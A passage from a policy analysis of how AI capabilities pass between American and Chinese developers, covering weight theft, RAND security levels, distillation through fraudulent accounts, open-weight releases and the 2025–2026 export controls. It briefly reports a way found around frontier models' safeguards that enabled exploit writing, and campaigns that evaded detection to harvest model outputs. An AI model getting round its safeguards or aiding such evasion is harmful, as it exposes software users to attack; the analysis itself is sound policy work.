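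Vetting by nationality is poorly suited to these cases. The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* (2025) describes Li as a Chinese national, so such a rule would have covered him. But the alleged beneficiary was an American company, and xAI would have lost one of its first 20 employees. OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it, which suggests that documents hold only a small part of the know-how that moves between companies. Lin's ruling doesn't restrict most of the rest, because it allows people to describe their past work as long as they don't disclose specific secrets.

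### What a stolen model would give a rival

A thief with enough chips could use stolen weights the same day, but would still lack what it takes to build the next model. With no company monitoring its use, the thief could also run the stolen model without limit to produce training data for other models. At the lags measured in mid-2026, established Chinese developers would match a stolen American model in four to eight months anyway. Most of the advantage from stealing it would therefore last about that long, unless the stolen model sped up their own research.

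Much of the debate about protecting weights uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They listed 38 types of attack and defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
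| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Developers rarely publish a rating on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger protection for its weights, including limits on how much data can leave the servers that hold them. It said the measures were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state-backed attackers, which puts them below level 4. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends level 2, 3 or 4 depending on what a model can do, but does not say which level the company has reached. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement and gave level 5 as an example of protection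 that one company can't provide alone.

Limits on outgoing data work because weights are so large. Copying a 1.4-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3, would take about 130 days over a connection limited to one megabit a second, while an algorithmic secret of a few lines would take less than a second. A server that runs a public service has to send answers to customers, so a company can set a much lower limit on a storage server.

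There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading model's weights, although such a theft might go unnoticed. The confirmed losses involve other information. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. The *New York Times* revealed the breach more than a year later. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, which included no model weights or training code.

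The best-known leak of model weights began in February 2023, when Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online. Hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford team trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than the original. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, so the leak gave outsiders a Llama model less than five months before they could have had one anyway.

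The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers posted an older model. Screening Meta's or Mistral's staff by nationality would not have prevented either leak, because both companies had given the weights to outsiders and lost control of what they did with them.

### Training on a rival's answers

Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But a rival can get around controls by distilling a model against its owner's terms, without contacting the owner's staff.

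On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The exchanges concentrated on Claude's strengths, such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

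OpenAI had made a similar complaint that month, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google also reported attempts to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, but didn't name those responsible. In June Anthropic accused a fourth Chinese company, Alibaba, in a letter to a Senate committee. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that this accusation involved about 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges.

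The amount of text obtained depends on both the number of exchanges and their length. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 7,700 per exchange. The other rows of this table are estimates based on the same length per exchange.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
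| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 100 billion |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 220 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 into another model takes around 4 billion tokens. By that standard, MiniMax and Alibaba had far more than enough, and Moonshot had plenty. The traffic that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek looks too small to have transferred Claude's general ability, though it may have helped with particular tasks, such as grading answers during training. DeepSeek may also have used accounts that Anthropic missed.

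Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It did not publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it supports controls on chip exports and argues that distillation makes Chinese companies' progress look more independent than it is. None of the three companies had responded publicly when the news site TechInformed reported the accusations. That is weak evidence either way, but it leaves Anthropic's account as the only detailed one.

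### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports the company's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. Six days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. He alleged that the company ran a sophisticated internal system to do this and kept changing how it gained access to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

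The dates limit how much Fable can have contributed. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to general use on 9 June, suspended it days later to comply with a government directive and restored it on 1 July. Outsiders had less than three weeks to question it before Moonshot announced K3. That is long enough to collect many answers for the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on such a large model before then. Earlier versions of Claude could have contributed for longer. If Kratsios is right about the chips, those chips may explain more of K3's strength than distillation does.

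On 27 July, China's commerce ministry responded to the threats of sanctions in a statement that CSET published in English as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that the ministry called American conduct typical "AI hegemonism" and promised all necessary measures if the United States harmed Chinese interests.

Kratsios condemned only large-scale, covert distillation and called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said offenders could face financial sanctions or be put on the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security opened a formal investigation into whether Chinese companies were getting advanced American chips, according to Leo Schwartz of The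 Information. By mid-October the US government had put none of the accused open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation, as Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

Companies have done more of the practical work. OpenAI cut off users linked to Alibaba in June. Anthropic has built systems to detect suspicious patterns, shares information with other developers, and in October changed its service to make Claude's reasoning harder to collect. Detection is difficult because the traffic is spread across many accounts. Anthropic's figures average about 700 exchanges per account for the first three companies and about 1,200 for Alibaba, and a busy programmer could reach the same totals. When Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it.

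These controls also burden honest customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts most often came through those programmes. Some of the accused companies also have lawful access. The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google have served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Export rules on AI don't restrict these subsidiaries. Google's usage policies ban them from distilling its models, but Google has to detect distillation to enforce the ban.

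### How much distillation is worth

The compute saved by distillation varies greatly by subject. Epoch AI finds that when DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, it cut the training compute needed several-fold on a hard science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across many subjects is only several-fold, which is worth about five months by the earlier rough calculation. Ending distillation would therefore lengthen a seven-month lag to about a year if followers had no substitute. No control on people discussed so far appears likely to add as much delay, but the five-month estimate depends on a guess about compute savings.

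Smaller copies of a model are less capable. R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, one with 7 billion scored 55.5, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Distilled models may also do worse in ordinary use than on popular tests, especially on tasks that need broad factual knowledge.

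Distillation also can't replace a developer's own training by trial and error. To build a strong reasoning model, a company still needs a large collection of tasks with checkable results and the systems to run them. A leading developer can limit distillation further by keeping its best models private or offering them only to chosen customers, but it would give up revenue and leave the public with weaker models.

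The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. That forecast is about chips, but Washington is restricting chips and distillation at the same time, so it would be hard to identify the cause of any slowdown in 2027.

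### What developers give away or sell

An open-weight release gives everyone the finished model at once, including governments the developer would never accept as customers. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this, but the company couldn't enforce them once the files were public.

Most developers who release weights keep their data and much of their training code private, but users can still distil from the models, and no one can stop them by closing an account. The White House supports open-weight models because American companies and researchers benefit from them too. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so a ban on releases by American developers would not affect the main supply.

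Followers can also buy training data. Ibrahim Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms are selling it to Chinese laboratories while policymakers concentrate on chips. He cites Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor as examples of the industry. These companies work directly with AI developers to build specialised data that no one can collect from the web.

This trade matters because it can turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. When a data company pays a doctor or programmer to write a difficult task and explain how to judge the answer, it records skill that would otherwise stay in that person's head. The buyer also gets some of the checkable tasks that distillation doesn't supply. Dagher argues that the government could stop the sales under existing law. They should be easier to police than conversations between engineers, because each sale has a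 seller, a contract and a payment. But Chinese companies could hire their own experts or buy elsewhere, and there is no good estimate of how long stopping the sales would delay them.

### The routes compared

The speeds in this table are rough judgements for a capable follower that already has enough chips.

| Route | Speed | What it transfers | Control that could touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee takes files | Months or years to put to use | Designs, code, methods | Limits on access, alarms for copying, prosecution |
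| Employee changes jobs | Weeks to months | Methods and tacit skill | Non-compete clauses, visa and exit rules |
| Theft of weights | Days | A finished model | Security at the developer |
| Distillation | Weeks to months | Part of a model's ability | Account checks, hidden reasoning, sanctions |
| Open-weight release | Same day | A finished model | Limits on release, only before it happens |
| Sale of training data | Weeks, plus training time | Tasks and expert judgement | Export control on the seller |

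Vetting foreign staff could affect the first two routes and make theft of weights by an insider a little harder, but it would do nothing about the other three. The estimate of five months for distillation is also probably too high, because developers can substitute one route for another. A developer shut out of Claude could instead distil from the best open-weight model, which is only a few months behind.

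## Controls imposed on AI models and researchers in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, the American and Chinese governments have issued orders meant to close some of the routes by which AI know-how spreads. The United States restricted model weights and later the use of two finished models. China first imposed controls on researchers' passports, then on company takeovers and technology exports. These measures are too recent, or were too brief, to have visibly changed how far anyone lags behind the frontier. They are better evidence of what governments can enforce and what their attempts disrupt.

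### The weights rule nobody had to obey

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reports that companies would also need a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download.

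The second exemption would have narrowed the control every time an open model improved. Open models were about four months behind closed ones in early 2026. If officials had judged a model's power by test results, the rule would by then have covered little more than each developer's latest and unreleased models.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had 120 days to comply. In May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nobody had yet needed a licence for weights, so the episode can't show whether the control would have slowed a rival. Companies with closed weights don't send them to customers, and a licence requirement wouldn't stop theft, so the control would mainly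 have affected where American developers could run their own models abroad.

Chinese officials still took an interest. Six days after the American announcement, CCID, a think tank under China's industry ministry, published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a partial translation that it hoped would help government departments.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The method reportedly let users find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

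On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. The department often sends such "is informed" letters to chip companies, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one to restrict an AI model or to cover every foreigner.

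Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included.

Officials have given different accounts of how the decision came about. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, would not confirm to Congress that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, and said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model with broken safeguards and came under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

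A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for handling future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

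OpenAI got no public letter, but it limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government asked it to. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process that Trump set up on 2 June. Michael agreed that export controls were a proper way to keep companies in line. By these accounts, the control also gave officials leverage over an American company, which is a separate purpose from keeping know-how away from China.

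### Does using a model count as receiving it?

The order was lawful only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. For users inside the United States, that would have to be a "release" of technology, which Harvard Law Review considers a stretch because users never see the weights or code. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions that the Bureau issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 and still has on its website, which held that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the Bureau power over remote use, which suggests that the Bureau does not already have it.

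The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Bureau require a licence for exports that risk reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for concern about those services, but it finds no precedent for restricting every foreigner in every country, including Canadians and Britons, because of that concern.

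Other laws would have been no better suited. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred officials from using it against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The department could have put the models on its control list, but it had withdrawn the planned entry for model weights a year earlier. Mayer Brown suggests the Bureau could still publish technical thresholds under a temporary category for new technologies, so that every developer would know which models officials worry about.

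Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court had little left to block, and there appears to be no published ruling on the merits. The government could therefore use the same power again.

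The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since restricted remote use of chips, using a different approach. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Because the rule restricts what the chips may be used for, officials don't have to argue that logging in from Shanghai is an export. This works for chips because the regulations plainly cover them, but whether the regulations also cover models is disputed.

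### What the shutdown could and couldn't test

An 18-day order could hardly have measurably changed the lag between American and Chinese developers. The frontier has recently advanced about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, or 0.7 points in 18 days, which is far less than the margin of error on a single model's score. The order could also withhold only the know-how a rival might get by distilling these two models, because users had never had the weights or the training methods. Older Claude models and other companies' models remained available. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 sixteen days after the order ended, but nobody can say whether it would have been better or earlier without the order.

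The order's stated purpose was to prevent misuse. Any cyberattacks it prevented are as hard to count as prevented leaks of secrets.

It was a better test of whether a rule based on nationality is practical. An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and network location, none of which proves citizenship. To obey such a rule without a shutdown, the company would have to check the identity documents of every customer, including Americans. The second letter named trusted organisations and allowed their foreign employees access, which shows that officials soon found the rule too broad.

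The order also immediately affected Anthropic staff who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. They lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for longer, while competitors' staff kept working as usual. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American developers out of their own best models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading developers were born abroad. That overstates the effect, because many of those staff are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order exempted.

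Rivals used the shutdown to advertise. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as free of borders. Japan's Sakana promised frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order, but a company can't build a model overnight, so the order can have changed little more than their timing and marketing. The two also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, rose from less than 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among its top models in 2026, though most of that rise must have come before June.

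The lasting damage is probably to trust in American AI. Some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. A foreign company that builds a product on an American model now has to plan for losing access without notice. No good estimate exists of how many customers have left for that reason.

### Keeping researchers and companies in China

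China first restricted travel by its own experts. In March 2025, soon after the release of R1, DeepSeek staff began handing over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The formal reason was that their work could expose them to state or commercial secrets. Around the same time, officials warned leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared that the entrepreneurs would reveal technical details, that American companies would buy valuable technology, or that the US government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

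By May 2026 the curbs had spread to other private companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) names Alibaba and reports that people doing advanced AI work of strategic importance need official approval before they go abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) points out that Beijing had long held the passports of academics and state company executives but had not applied such controls so widely to private companies. It is unclear whether seniority or the type of work decides who needs approval. Many of the curbs were informal at first, and companies presented them sometimes as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance. The exit rules of September 2026 give officials a firmer legal basis for them.

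In April 2026 Chinese officials also demanded that Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. They barred Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. Buying a company is one of the few quick ways to get people who already know how to work together, so these measures were better aimed at tacit skill than a rule about documents would have been. But Meta had announced the purchase in December 2025, so it may already have learned a good deal from Manus's staff.

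Later that month, Chinese agencies told AI companies including Moonshot and ByteDance to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. Moonshot and several other start-ups then considered moving their legal registration from offshore jurisdictions back to mainland China. So far, the clearest reported effect of Beijing's measures has been on where companies register rather than on the spread of know-how.

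Nobody has published a count of refused trips or of researchers who left before the curbs reached them. The Next Web cites a Stanford finding that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, but most of that period came before the curbs, and American visa policy and Chinese salaries also changed during it. Enforcement will get harder as the number of people affected grows from a few DeepSeek staff to perhaps several thousand.

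Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, argues that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent. Britain's old ban on emigration kept artisans abroad who feared punishment if they came home. A Chinese researcher at an American company may also stay abroad if returning means giving up a passport. China has gained a lot from scientists who came back, and taking passports could stop more researchers from returning than from leaving.

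### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed much broader controls. The commerce ministry's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. CSET explains that the catalogue bans the export of some technologies outright and restricts the export of many more.

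In ifeng's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said the revision would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies, including AI that writes and alters malicious code. It would restrict exports of the other 26, such as AI that helps find software flaws. Most entries have specific technical thresholds, and the ministry promises to remove technologies as they become outdated. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets partly by rank. A threshold based on rank would move with the frontier, unlike the American rule's fixed number of operations.

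For restricted technology, the burden depends on how a company takes it abroad:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Export control applies |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Releases the technology as open source | Automatic licence available |
| Offers the model through an app, website or programming interface | Not a controlled export |
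| Shares technology that is already public | Not controlled |

China's draft would control movement of the technology and leave remote use alone, whereas Washington's June order tried to control who could use a model whose weights never moved. The draft is easier to comply with, because a company knows whether it has installed a model on a customer's server and doesn't need to know anyone's nationality. But it doesn't restrict distillation, and a foreign rival can still download whatever Chinese developers release openly.

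The draft would therefore most affect know-how that Chinese companies don't publish, such as the software that runs a large computing cluster. The draft would matter much more if those companies stopped releasing their best models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July report that Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

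The ministry says that open-source releases will receive an automatic licence almost as soon as a company files the form, but the filing requirement gives officials a point at which they could later refuse. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke interprets the proposal as Beijing making clear that it can shut off its open models, though it isn't doing so. The ministry describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

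One part has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of its owner. The last requirement would apply to a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. On the form, companies must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. The form also covers exports already under way. If companies answer honestly, Beijing will learn more about these transfers than American auditors have learned about deemed exports.

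Public comment closed on 15 November. There appears to be no final version yet, so registration continues, and officials have made no licensing decisions under the new entries that would show how strictly they will apply them. It is also too early to see any effect on open releases. A fall in their number next year would be weak evidence of one, because Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to close their models.

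### Bar, vet, restrict or let go

The harshest option is to bar foreign staff from working with frontier models. According to a report in The Information cited by Just Security, American officials suggested this before the executive order of 2 June but dropped it after companies objected. The report doesn't name the officials. Michael has publicly cited past limits on foreigners' use of technology as a precedent for controlling AI companies, but that is not the same as calling for a ban on foreign staff.

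The strongest objection to a ban is that Chinese developers hardly need American-trained staff, as DeepSeek's mostly home-grown team shows, while American developers depend heavily on foreign researchers. Supporters could answer that a single insider can take a secret worth millions, and that a ban covering only the most secret projects would affect few people. That is a fair argument for restricting access to those projects, but a weaker one for restricting it by nationality, since three of the four known spies at Los Alamos were Americans.

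Just Security's contributors would vet people according to the harm they could do. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued a week before the Anthropic letter, gives this position some official support. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their most advanced models, and lists staff vetting as one form that help could take. An agency could withhold sensitive information about a candidate and send the company only a recommendation on access. That would ease the conflict with California's disclosure law, which Congress could also override for a few sensitive jobs. For those jobs, the contributors suggest repeated checks adapted from the government's security clearance guidelines, which consider foreign influence and money troubles.

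Vetting can miss people who become a risk only later, as Linwei Ding apparently did at Google. Defenders can reply that they want repeated checks and logs of staff activity for this reason. Fairness is a harder problem, because a researcher who loses access over a secret recommendation may never learn the reason or get a chance to correct a mistake. After the China Initiative, many scientists of Chinese descent would expect to be the ones harmed by such mistakes.

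A third approach is to restrict publication. Among governments, Beijing now comes closest to doing this. Its draft would require a company to get a licence before releasing restricted technology as open source, even if the licence were granted automatically. Scher has studied how governments could verify wider limits on frontier AI research. Such limits would hinder universities most, including those in the leading country, and the strongest rivals least, since those rivals matched o1 within months by working from hints. The best argument for limits is that they could hold back weaker groups. A criminal gang or small state that can't rediscover a method might be unable to use it for years if nobody publishes it. Restricting publication is therefore more useful against misuse than against China.

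Graylin and Rosenwasser want Washington to give up on containment. They would keep American models open to the world, regulate them firmly at home, cooperate with other countries where interests overlap, and build a social safety net before AI displaces workers. Their main evidence is that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of chip controls. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, and the leading Chinese companies still complain about a lack of chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser also concede that a model with strong hacking ability and failed safeguards could give a hostile actor a real advantage. Delaying such an actor by even four months could give software companies time to fix their products.

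Their best reply is that a delay helps only if defenders use it, and the June order kept Mythos 5 from defenders too. American organisations that protect power grids and other critical systems had to wait two weeks for permission to use it. A government that wants to use a delay to make repairs would have to exempt these organisations from the first day, so it would have to decide whom to trust before the emergency starts.
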